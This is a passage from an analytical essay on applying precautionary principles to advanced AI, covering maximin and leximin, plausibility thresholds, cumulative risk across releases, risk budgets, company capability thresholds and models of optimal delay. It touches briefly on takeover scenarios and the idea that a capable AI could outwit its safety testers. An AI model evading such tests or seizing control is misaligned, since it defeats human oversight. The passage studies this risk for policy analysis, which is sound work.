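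Every option now has a worst case of 10, so maximin ranks them equally and leximin has to break the tie. The outcomes, ordered from worst to best, are 10, 90, 90 for building now, 10, 60, 60 for never building, and 10, 30, 65 for delay. Leximin therefore selects building now. Adding one column has changed the choice under a cautious rule from never building to building now. The change would be the same even if the pandemic had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and AI had an even chance of killing everyone.

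Expected value is much less sensitive to the addition. Let *p* be the probability that AI fails and *r* the probability that the pandemic comes, and suppose that neither affects the other:

- Build now: 90 − 80*p*
- Never build: 60 − 50*r*

Building now is worth more when *p* is below 37.5% + 0.625*r*. A 1% chance of a pandemic (*r*) therefore raises the threshold only from 37.5% to about 38.1%.

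A small change in the numbers would also break the tie under maximin. If the pandemic left the present generation at 11, the worst case would be 11 for delay and never building and 10 for building now, so maximin would reject building now. If the pandemic left them at 9, maximin would select building now. Timing alone could make this difference, because people who die in a later catastrophe have lived more of their lives. It seems absurd for a decision about humanity's survival to depend on which of two disasters would come a few months earlier, regardless of how likely each is.

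### Splitting and merging states

Another problem with leximin is that its ranking depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. AI could fail by escaping its makers' control or by obeying someone who wants to kill everyone. If the table lists these separately, and each leaves the present generation at 10 when people build now, the ranking changes. If someone then split the pandemic into one caused by a virus and one caused by a bacterium, the ranking would change back.

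| What the table lists | Build now | Never build | Leximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI failure, one pandemic | 10, 90, 90 | 10, 60, 60 | Build now |
| Two AI failures, one pandemic | 10, 10, 90, 90 | 10, 60, 60, 60 | Never build |
| Two AI failures, two pandemics | 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 60, 60, 60 | Build now |

These rows all describe the same world. Merging any two states in which every option does equally well would stop leximin from selecting never building in the middle row, but only because the figures match exactly. If building now gave 11 instead of 10 in one of the AI failures, the two states would stay separate and leximin would again select never building in that row.

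Maximin doesn't have this problem, since splitting a state doesn't change the worst outcome. But someone still has to decide which states to include, and maximin's verdict no longer held once the pandemic was added. Buchak notes that anyone applying maximin needs some probability threshold for including states, even though the rule itself doesn't use probabilities.

### Peterson's incoherence theorem

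The philosopher Martin Peterson made the charge more formally in 2006. He argued that a precautionary principle can't serve as a rule for choosing between actions, because it contradicts ordinary standards of rational choice. His argument uses the fairly modest principle that if two options might each lead to equally bad deaths, and neither danger is negligible, people should choose the option that is sufficiently less likely to do so.

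Peterson combines this with some standard conditions, such as a consistent ranking of the options, and one of his own, which he calls Archimedean. Suppose a hospital changes an operation so that fewer patients recover fully and more are left with a limp. The Archimedean condition implies that some reduction in deaths would exactly make up for the extra limps. Roughly speaking, the contradiction arises because the precautionary principle favours the less deadly operation outright, whereas the Archimedean condition allows the two to be equally good.

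Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but rejects several of its assumptions. One objection is that Peterson's framework requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when nobody has one. For example, when manufacturers began using the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, no list of outcomes would have included that damage. Nobody has a complete list for AI either. But this objection doesn't help anyone who wants to use maximin, which also needs a list of outcomes.

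Boyer-Kassem also argues that the Archimedean condition begs the question, because anyone who thinks that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe already rejects the condition. That answers the charge of contradiction, but Harsanyi's objection about continuity still applies to anyone who says that no benefit could justify even the smallest increase in the probability of a catastrophe.

Boyer-Kassem's most useful objection is that Peterson's principle ranks options only by the most likely way each could kill people. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on the example, suppose the first method would kill the repair team if a particular valve failed, which has a 10% chance of happening. The second would kill them if any of five devices exploded, and each has a separate 4% chance of exploding. Peterson's principle favours the second method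 because 4% is less than 10%, even though the total chance of death is 20% with the second method and 10% with the first. If someone described the five explosions as a single event, the principle would favour the first method instead.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each with a 1% chance, someone who compared each one separately with a 3% chance of a pandemic would conclude that the pandemic was the greater danger. Any sensible precautionary principle has to add up the chances of all the ways an option could lead to catastrophe.

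In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson replied that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem responded in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that the charge of incoherence remains unproven. Boyer-Kassem seems right that the theorem doesn't refute every precautionary principle. But the repair requires adding up the ways an option might go wrong, and that takes at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Maximin appealed to people partly because it seemed to avoid the need for such estimates.

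### Screening out fanciful harms

The natural response to Manson's objection is to require more than a bare possibility, as Gardiner does by counting only realistic outcomes. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, explain this by analogy with the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. Stealing one cent is strictly speaking theft, but a court shouldn't take up the case. Similarly, regulators can ignore a food additive that gives someone a one-in-19-billion lifetime chance of cancer.

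Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that people should test whether a threat is plausible before considering how bad it would be. Defenders of precaution usually accept weaker evidence for worse harms, so without this test anyone could win an argument by inventing a terrible enough disaster. The fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health, for example, fails this test because it has no credible scientific basis.

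A plausibility condition limits a precautionary principle to realistic catastrophes. This excludes Pascal's vengeful God and the fear that crossing a street will start a world war. It also answers the objection that precaution forbids all risky progress. A new phone or a faster train may injure people, but nobody has good grounds for thinking that either could end civilisation, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

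The harder question is how much evidence to require, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If people may act only once they have good evidence that an activity is dangerous, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for. The clearest possible evidence that AI can take over the world would be a takeover, which is what precautions are supposed to prevent. But if almost any evidence is enough, people may have to act before they know what would help. Someone who knows only that AI might be dangerous can't tell whether a pause would make it safer or just let a less careful company take the lead.

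Turner and Hartzell don't think anyone can solve this. They argue that precautionary principles sound plausible because they are vague, and that making them precise exposes them to objections such as Manson's. A vague principle may still help rally people who care about health and the environment, but it can't guide particular decisions. Their objection is too pessimistic about clear cases, since everyone can agree that the 5G scare fails the test without agreeing on an exact threshold, but it is serious near the boundary. Suppose the threshold is 1%. If experts estimate the chance of the pandemic at 0.9%, it is excluded from the table and maximin selects never building. If they revise the estimate to 1.1%, maximin produces a tie and leximin selects building now.

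Probability estimates may also be unreliable. In an example from Carter and Peterson, a scientist estimates that a chemical has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so the chemical seems safer as the evidence gets worse. Carter and Peterson rightly find this unacceptable, because the true danger could be much higher.

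Hopster replies that multiplying is correct when people hold the outcome fixed at the realistic worst case. This makes some sense for sea levels, where a shaky forecast may mean that the water could rise further than expected, and a wide enough worst case already covers that. It works less well for extinction, where the outcome can't get any worse but its probability can still be higher than anyone thinks. A better approach is to include the chance that the estimate is wrong. If there is a 99% chance that the one-in-a-billion estimate is wrong, and the chemical would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing cancer, the overall probability is 0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 1/1,000, or almost one in 1,000. This method's weakness is that the one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

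### Whether both catastrophes are plausible

Steel points out that even a good plausibility condition doesn't remove the contradiction if the remedy's harms also meet that condition. So we need to apply the same test to the pandemic and the AI failure. Hopster suggests several signs that a threat is real, including a mechanism that scientists understand, independent lines of evidence, expert agreement, and historical precedents. He also asks whether the system is likely to produce surprises.

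An AI catastrophe shows some of these signs, since many experts take it seriously and AI agents have already surprised their makers, but it has no precedent and experts disagree widely about its probability. A catastrophic pandemic shows most of the signs more clearly. How infections spread is well understood, and natural plagues have killed large parts of populations, though none has killed everyone. Porter and Gibbons treated engineered pandemics as an established danger and misaligned AI as a disputed one. Anyone who thinks the evidence about AI justifies precaution can hardly dismiss pandemics as fanciful.

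But the pandemic column in the table depends on a much more specific claim. A catastrophic pandemic has to arrive while people are holding back from advanced AI, a safe advanced AI has to be able to stop it, and vaccines, quarantines and less powerful AI tools all have to fail. Suppose the chance of such a pandemic is 4%, with an even chance that advanced AI would stop it and an even chance that nothing else would. The danger of going without advanced AI is then 4% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1%. There is less evidence for the last two steps than for the first, because nobody has seen an AI stop a pandemic. And an AI that can design vaccines might help someone design a virus, which would add to the danger of building it.

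Catastrophe from AI requires several steps as well, but the forecasters' estimates, which range from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned experts' 20%, already combine them. If only the chance of catastrophe matters, the concerned experts should consider building AI 20 times as dangerous as going without it, while the sceptics should consider going without it about eight times as dangerous as building it. Both dangers may therefore pass the test without being equal.

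How long people hold back also matters. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that only advanced AI could prevent. The risk is then about 0.5% over a five-year pause and about 39% over a 500-year ban. The second figure may be far too high, because people would probably find other defences over such a long time. Still, while someone can reasonably call it fanciful that the decisive pandemic will arrive during a short pause, it is much harder to say that humanity will never face a danger for which it needs advanced AI.

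### Choosing between two real dangers

Some defenders of precaution try to settle such conflicts without comparing the dangers. Steel discusses the philosopher Per Sandin's suggestion that a precaution is always against a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and on Sandin's view the risk of breeding resistant bacteria is not relevant. By the same reasoning, a ban on AI would be a precaution against an AI takeover, and its effect on pandemics would not be relevant. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore a serious side effect of one's own decision. That seems right, since the people who would die in the pandemic have as much reason to care about the decision as anyone else.

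Another suggestion relies on the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. An AI company whose system killed everyone would have caused their deaths, whereas a government that banned AI would only have failed to save people from a virus. Steel replies that passing a regulation is itself an action. A government that bans AI is more like someone who blocks an ambulance than someone who forgets to call one. Blocking an ambulance can be justified, for instance if its brakes have failed and it is heading for a crowd, but this depends on how likely the ambulance is to hit someone and how much the patient needs it.

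In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends strong precaution as a rule about the burden of proof. Under this rule, companies must research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, but they don't have to eliminate every risk, and regulators may still consider trade-offs. This avoids paralysis, because a company can meet its burden and proceed. Asking the company for the evidence is also reasonable, since it knows the most about its product and expects to profit from it. But regulators must still decide how much evidence is enough. If they demand proof that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe, no company can supply it, and the rule becomes a ban, with all the problems of one.

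Comparing the dangers therefore seems unavoidable. Hopster warns that such calculations can give false precision, and that people who insist on exact figures often leave out the worst outcomes because they can't quantify them. Comparing ranges can reduce this problem. Hopster recommends paying attention to the top of a realistic range, so that a danger estimated at between 0.001% and 10% counts as a 10% danger. The same method must apply to both AI and pandemics, because using the highest estimate for one and a best guess for the other would decide the matter in advance. If the ranges overlap heavily, precaution alone can't settle whether to build.

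Manson and Sunstein's objection therefore defeats any principle that forbids something merely because it could cause a catastrophe. It also defeats the simple argument that maximin favours never building AI because life without AI is safe. It doesn't defeat a precautionary principle that applies only to realistic catastrophes and takes account of the dangers of its own remedy. Such a principle can still favour restraint, provided that AI is the larger danger and restraint would reduce it. Governments can make a pause safer by funding vaccines, disease surveillance and narrow AI tools, which all make it less likely that people will face a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped.

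## Judging one AI release or the whole course of development

AI companies release one system after another, each usually somewhat more capable than the last, and never face a single decision about whether to build superintelligence. A precautionary principle that applies only to dangers above some probability may therefore permit every release, even if the whole series is likely to end in catastrophe.

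### Risks that build up in small steps

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Time for caution* (2022), argues that this is a problem for precautionary principles in general. These principles call for action once a possible harm is bad enough and likely enough, and people like them partly because they seem to stop governments from delaying action on serious dangers. But many serious dangers build up gradually. One cigarette hardly changes the chance of lung cancer, so a precautionary principle applied to each cigarette separately would never require a smoker to stop.

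Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle must cover a series of choices over time, so it must specify how those choices count together. Even then, people can keep putting off action because thresholds are usually vague. A smoker who means to stop before the danger becomes serious can always have one more cigarette, because no single one makes it serious.

People may also ignore risks that they have already survived. Suppose a climber will accept at most a 10% chance of dying on mountains, and each expedition has a 2% chance of killing them. Five expeditions carry a total risk of about 9.6% and six carry 11.4%, so the climber plans to stop after five. But after surviving the fifth, a climber who counts only the risks still ahead can plan another five at the same 9.6% risk, and can keep doing this without ever reaching the limit.

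### One system or all of them

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). Any one new system probably has a tiny chance of causing extinction, and its value to hospitals, public services and the economy may be large. Vredenburgh thinks that if a regulator considers only that system, the precautionary principle would probably require releasing it. It might be more accurate to say that the principle wouldn't apply and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour release. But if the regulator considers all decisions to develop advanced AI together, the total risk may be high enough for the principle to recommend caution.

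The principle does not determine which of these scopes is right. The regulator cannot find a choice that is acceptable at both, because they lead to opposite conclusions. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to decide the scope, and doubts that politicians who have been so short-sighted about climate change will choose the one that leads to a ban.

Vredenburgh explains the problem's two forms with a distinction from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is the chance of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly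 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each of these disruptions might be survivable alone, like a single factory's greenhouse gas emissions.

With decisive risks, each slightly more advanced system adds to the probability of a catastrophe, while with accumulative risks, the harm itself gets worse as AI spreads. If one bank lets an AI system manage its investments and the system sells assets rashly, that bank may fail. If every bank uses the same system, they may all sell at once. A regulator who examined each bank's decision separately might find nothing seriously wrong with any of them.

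Accumulative risks may also give little warning. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no early failures to prompt stricter rules. An AI accident might similarly come too late to build support for a ban. Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring whole systems, much as central banks now run stress tests to see how well banks would withstand a sudden shock.

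Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's account of how humanity might survive AI prompted Vredenburgh's article. They agree with her "as a matter of politics", but they think an ideal application of the precautionary principle would require a ban at some point.

One of their reasons is that today's decisions affect later ones. The more people rely on AI, the harder it becomes to stop developing it, so a regulator should count this effect as part of the danger of this year's work. How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose the rest of AI development carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and the regulator's threshold is 1%. If this year's work makes development 10 percentage points more likely to continue, it adds 3 points of risk, which is above the threshold. If it makes development only 1 point more likely to continue, it adds 0.3 points, which is below it.

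Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if the danger rises every year, it must eventually pass any threshold, even if nobody can tell exactly when. This is convincing if AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, or if old systems remain in use and their dangers add up. In either case, a single year's work would eventually be too risky. But if each release carries the same 2% risk and the danger then passes, no release is riskier than the one before, and only the total risk crosses the threshold. The regulator then has to count risks that humanity has already survived, which the climber had trouble doing.

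### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that some readers had mistaken this figure for his estimate of the danger. He separately put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with "extreme caution".

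Häggström discusses the Faust parameter as a limit on the extinction risk from continued AI development. He says only that his own limit is far below the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He mainly warns against applying the limit to each release separately. Anyone who accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, humanity would probably be extinct.

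The arithmetic supports him. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving each one, and the total risk after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The total is 18.3% after 10 releases and 49.7% after 34, and it passes 50% at the 35th. To keep the total risk of 35 releases within 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700.

Aaronson's definition also suggests that the limit should cover the whole series of releases. He would accept a 2% risk in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and one release provides at most a small part of those answers. But anyone who adds up the risks of the whole series should also add up its benefits, including every cure it might eventually produce. Judging AI development as a whole therefore makes the danger look larger but doesn't automatically favour a ban.

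### When the risks are linked or change over time

The risks of different releases may not be independent, because many systems could rely on the same safety method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each release has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, the releases are safe. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total risk across all releases can never exceed 10%. Each safe release is also evidence that the method has no flaw, so after 10 safe releases the next carries a risk of only about 0.24%.

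The risk might also fall as safety research improves, or rise as systems become more capable. The table compares these possibilities using illustrative figures.

| How the risk behaves | First release | Total after 10 releases | Total after 35 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 2% each time | 2% | 18% | 51% |
| Shared safety method that may be flawed | 2% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Halves with each release | 2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
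| Grows by 0.1 percentage points with each release | 0.1% | 5.4% | 47% |

Over 35 releases, the last possibility is nearly as dangerous as a constant 2% risk, even though it carries by far the lowest risk at the first release. The shared flaw is much less dangerous in the long run, but the first five releases account for 6.7 of its 10 percentage points of risk, so a government that waited for the risk to build up before acting would be too late to avoid most of it.

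A record of safe releases is reassuring only if later systems resemble earlier ones. Häggström argues that AI companies' safety tests have seemed to work mostly because no model has yet been capable enough to seriously challenge them. If a flaw matters only in systems that can outwit their testers, even a long record of harmless chatbots provides little evidence about whether the first superintelligence will be safe.

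### A risk budget

An obvious remedy is to set one risk limit for the whole series of releases, with each release using up part of it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as such a budget. A company that wanted to improve its models' coding, for instance, could allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. *CENTRY* (2026) instead divides the budget for one AI system between its data, hardware and models.

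Neither of these divisions stops risk from accumulating, because a company could start a new budget with every system. An annual budget has a similar weakness. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the fictional example of keeping the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That limit may be sensible for damage people can repair, but a 1% annual risk of extinction accumulates to more than 50% over 69 years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Investigators can learn from one crash how to prevent the next, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. A budget for extinction risk therefore needs to cover the entire period of danger.

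The judgment also has to cover every company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic has acknowledged that the overall danger depends on many developers, and that Google DeepMind says its precautions will protect society only if others take similar ones. OpenAI's framework goes further and considers "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers do. Considering marginal risk makes the problem of scope worse. If five companies have equally dangerous systems, each can say that its own adds little to the danger from the other four, and all five systems stay in use.

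A shared risk budget would stop companies from arguing this way, but someone would have to measure how much risk each release adds. Keeping 35 releases within a total of 2% would require distinguishing a release with a 0.058% risk from one with a 0.58% risk, yet the forecasters discussed earlier gave estimates of the overall danger that differed by a factor of about 170. A budget is therefore more useful for showing that a 2% limit per release is far too generous than for deciding whether a particular release is within the limit.

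### A plan made in advance

Another approach is to choose a policy for the whole series at the start. A government that will accept a 10% risk could compare "release 35 systems" with "release five and then stop until safety methods improve". If each release carries a 2% risk, the total risk is 51% under the first plan and 9.6% under the second, so only the second is acceptable.

After five safe releases, however, the government is in the same position as the climber. Another five would carry a future risk of 9.6% and might be just as beneficial. If the government applies its 10% limit afresh each time, it will carry out the 35-release plan that it rejected at the start. It can avoid this only by making its original plan hard to abandon or by counting the risks it has already taken, which it is usually sensible to ignore because they can no longer be changed.

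Economists call this problem time inconsistency: people make a plan and later prefer to break it. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* studies it in a model where nobody knows whether they have already passed a tipping point. Imposing a precautionary principle at the start can help decision-makers commit to their plan. In the model, this is the best policy when they are unlikely to pass the tipping point early, because they would otherwise increase their activity too quickly. AI development may fit this case if early systems are fairly safe and their success encourages companies to move faster.

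A plan should still allow for learning. If researchers show during a pause that the next system carries a risk of 0.01% instead of 2%, the government has a good reason to resume. The success of the last five releases is a much weaker reason, especially if the next system is far more capable.

### A fixed capability limit

Governments could avoid adding up small probabilities by banning any system above a certain level of capability. This would also help with vague thresholds. Nobody knows exactly when AI becomes too dangerous, but governments can set a precise, if somewhat arbitrary, limit well below the likely danger level, as they do with speed limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests this kind of safety margin, for example setting the limit halfway to the level of a human expert.

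Most leading AI companies already have capability thresholds, but crossing one often means adding safeguards instead of stopping. Anterola and colleagues report that 9 of 12 published safety policies contained such thresholds and 8 set conditions for halting development. The thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on the extra harm the model would be expected to cause. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum standards that outsiders could check, but they found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

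A limit works only if it stays fixed, but companies can revise their own limits. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic put off defining a threshold for cyberattacks in one version of its policy, then dropped the category in a later version, in February 2026. Even a legal limit could rise by small steps, each too minor to seem dangerous, which would recreate the problem the limit was meant to solve.

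Capability limits are also much better suited to decisive risks than to accumulative ones. A ban on superintelligence would prevent a superintelligence from taking over, but it wouldn't restrict how many banks, armies and power companies depend on weaker systems. The 2040 collapse that Kasirzadeh describes could still happen. Preventing it would require limits on how widely people use AI, or at least the stress tests that Vredenburgh suggests.

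### Whether maximin escapes the problem

Plain maximin has no probability threshold, so it doesn't ignore a risk for being small. If a release could conceivably cause extinction and holding back could not, maximin rejects both that release and the whole series of releases, without any need to add up the risks.

But a regulator following this rule would have stopped AI development long ago. Häggström recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources without help. Under plain maximin, that uncertainty might have been enough to block the release. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic avoids such results but brings back a probability threshold. If a catastrophe has to be at least 5% likely to count, a single release with a 2% risk passes, but a series of 35 such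 releases doesn't.

Once a dangerous system exists, even plain maximin gives different results depending on whether it is applied to one release or to the whole course of development. Applied to single releases, it is extremely strict about the first dangerous one. But if a system already in use could kill everyone, maximin gives a company no reason to hold back another, just as it gave a country no reason to hold back when its rival might cause the same catastrophe. A world government choosing at the outset between the whole series and no advanced AI could still find that maximin favoured having none.

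## What delay costs people now alive

A world government that chose to forgo advanced AI would avoid the danger of the whole series of releases, but it would also give up whatever those systems might have done for people who are ill or old. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If a safe AI would lead to treatments for ageing and disease, each day of delay postpones those treatments by a day, and some of the people who die on the last day before the treatments arrive would otherwise have lived.

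Under maximin, these deaths count only if they change the worst case. Comparing whole generations doesn't help much, because a single figure for each generation hides what happens to its members. In the worked example, delay gives the present generation an average of 65 if AI turns out to be safe. That average could mean that everyone is at 65, or that half are at 90 while the other half die early and end up at 40. The uneven split describes delay better, because people who survive until the treatments arrive gain a great deal and everyone else gains nothing.

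### Future people and existing people

In 2003 Bostrom considered how much delay matters if every possible future person counts. A civilisation spread across many galaxies could support vastly more people than Earth can, so starting it later would prevent many lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would prevent only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would prevent all of them. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

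He noted even then that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts short those people's lives and ends their chance of much longer ones. Old age does the same, so those people have to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the danger of dying before the benefits arrive.

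Bostrom's 2026 working paper does this weighing for people now alive, without retracting the earlier argument. When readers objected to leaving out future people, he replied that he would not defend this view as correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complex ethics and is worth working out separately.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

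Let *x* be the probability that the launch fails and kills everyone at once. Launching increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

On these assumptions, people would live longer on average if they launched a system that had a 19 in 20 chance of killing them all.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If it added 10 years, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought rapid progress could bring, the break-even risk would be 20%, the same as the concerned experts' estimate of the danger.

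### How long to wait

People can also launch later, once safety research has made failure less likely. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch, and research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research raises people's chance of a long life by more than a year of ordinary deaths lowers it.

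For example, if the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. In that year, 2.5% of people die and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is eight months. If the risk is 50%, the first year lowers the risk by 5 points, while the loss from deaths is about 1.25 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

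| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research progresses very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and the best choice is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. If research progresses very fast, people don't need to wait long. The best delay is longest between these extremes, when the danger is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly.

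These figures give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, so Bostrom also discounts future years by 3% a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to about 44%.

Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which favours launching earlier. But extra years may matter less to people who already expect many, which favours caution. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He allows for this with a quite gentle curve from health economics. Someone whose preferences fit this curve would refuse the coin toss but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted value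 of their remaining life.

The table adds these changes one at a time. The delays assume that research removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
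| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Considerable danger remains even at the best launch date. On the assumptions in the last row, if the risk starts at 50%, people should launch when there is still about a 21% chance that everyone will die.

### Why the pause comes late

Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once superintelligence exists, but soon slow down. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the superintelligence itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with safety work. In his illustrative scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next 12 months and 5% a year for the five years after that.

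If such a system existed today with a 20% risk, the risk would fall to about 14% in the first four months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. Another year would remove only about half a percentage point. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years, compared with about four months if the risk starts at 5% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

The same reasoning favours building superintelligence quickly before pausing, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence would normally take 10 years to build and the initial risk is 20%. If people could build it immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost nine years ahead of schedule.

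This part of the argument depends on guesses about how quickly researchers would learn, and on the companies that raced to build the system stopping once they had it. Bostrom recognises that stopping would be hard in a close race, where the leader may be only a few months ahead. If they didn't stop, hurrying would bring the danger forward without the safety work that was supposed to justify it.

Tests can help decide when the pause should end. Bostrom considers people who don't know whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They test the system each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, the system takes five years to build, and testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, the system already exists, and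 testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people can launch sooner when a system keeps passing. Basing the launch date on test results therefore works better than fixing it in advance, provided decision-makers would wait after a failure.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied a similar trade-off but started from wealth rather than lifespan. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. By standard estimates, Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The risk from an extra year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption,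 and they should stop using AI once it is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the annual chance of extinction were 2%, the loss would be 12% and they shouldn't start.

When people should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

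Jones then looks at a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting growth of 10% a year. He also considers what happens if a successful AI halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Utility from each doubling of consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
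| About the same each time | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%. Longer life makes much more difference because it doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's results therefore support Bostrom's view that the best reason for taking the risk is medical. They also suggest that anyone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should be very cautious.

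Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was best in some cases.

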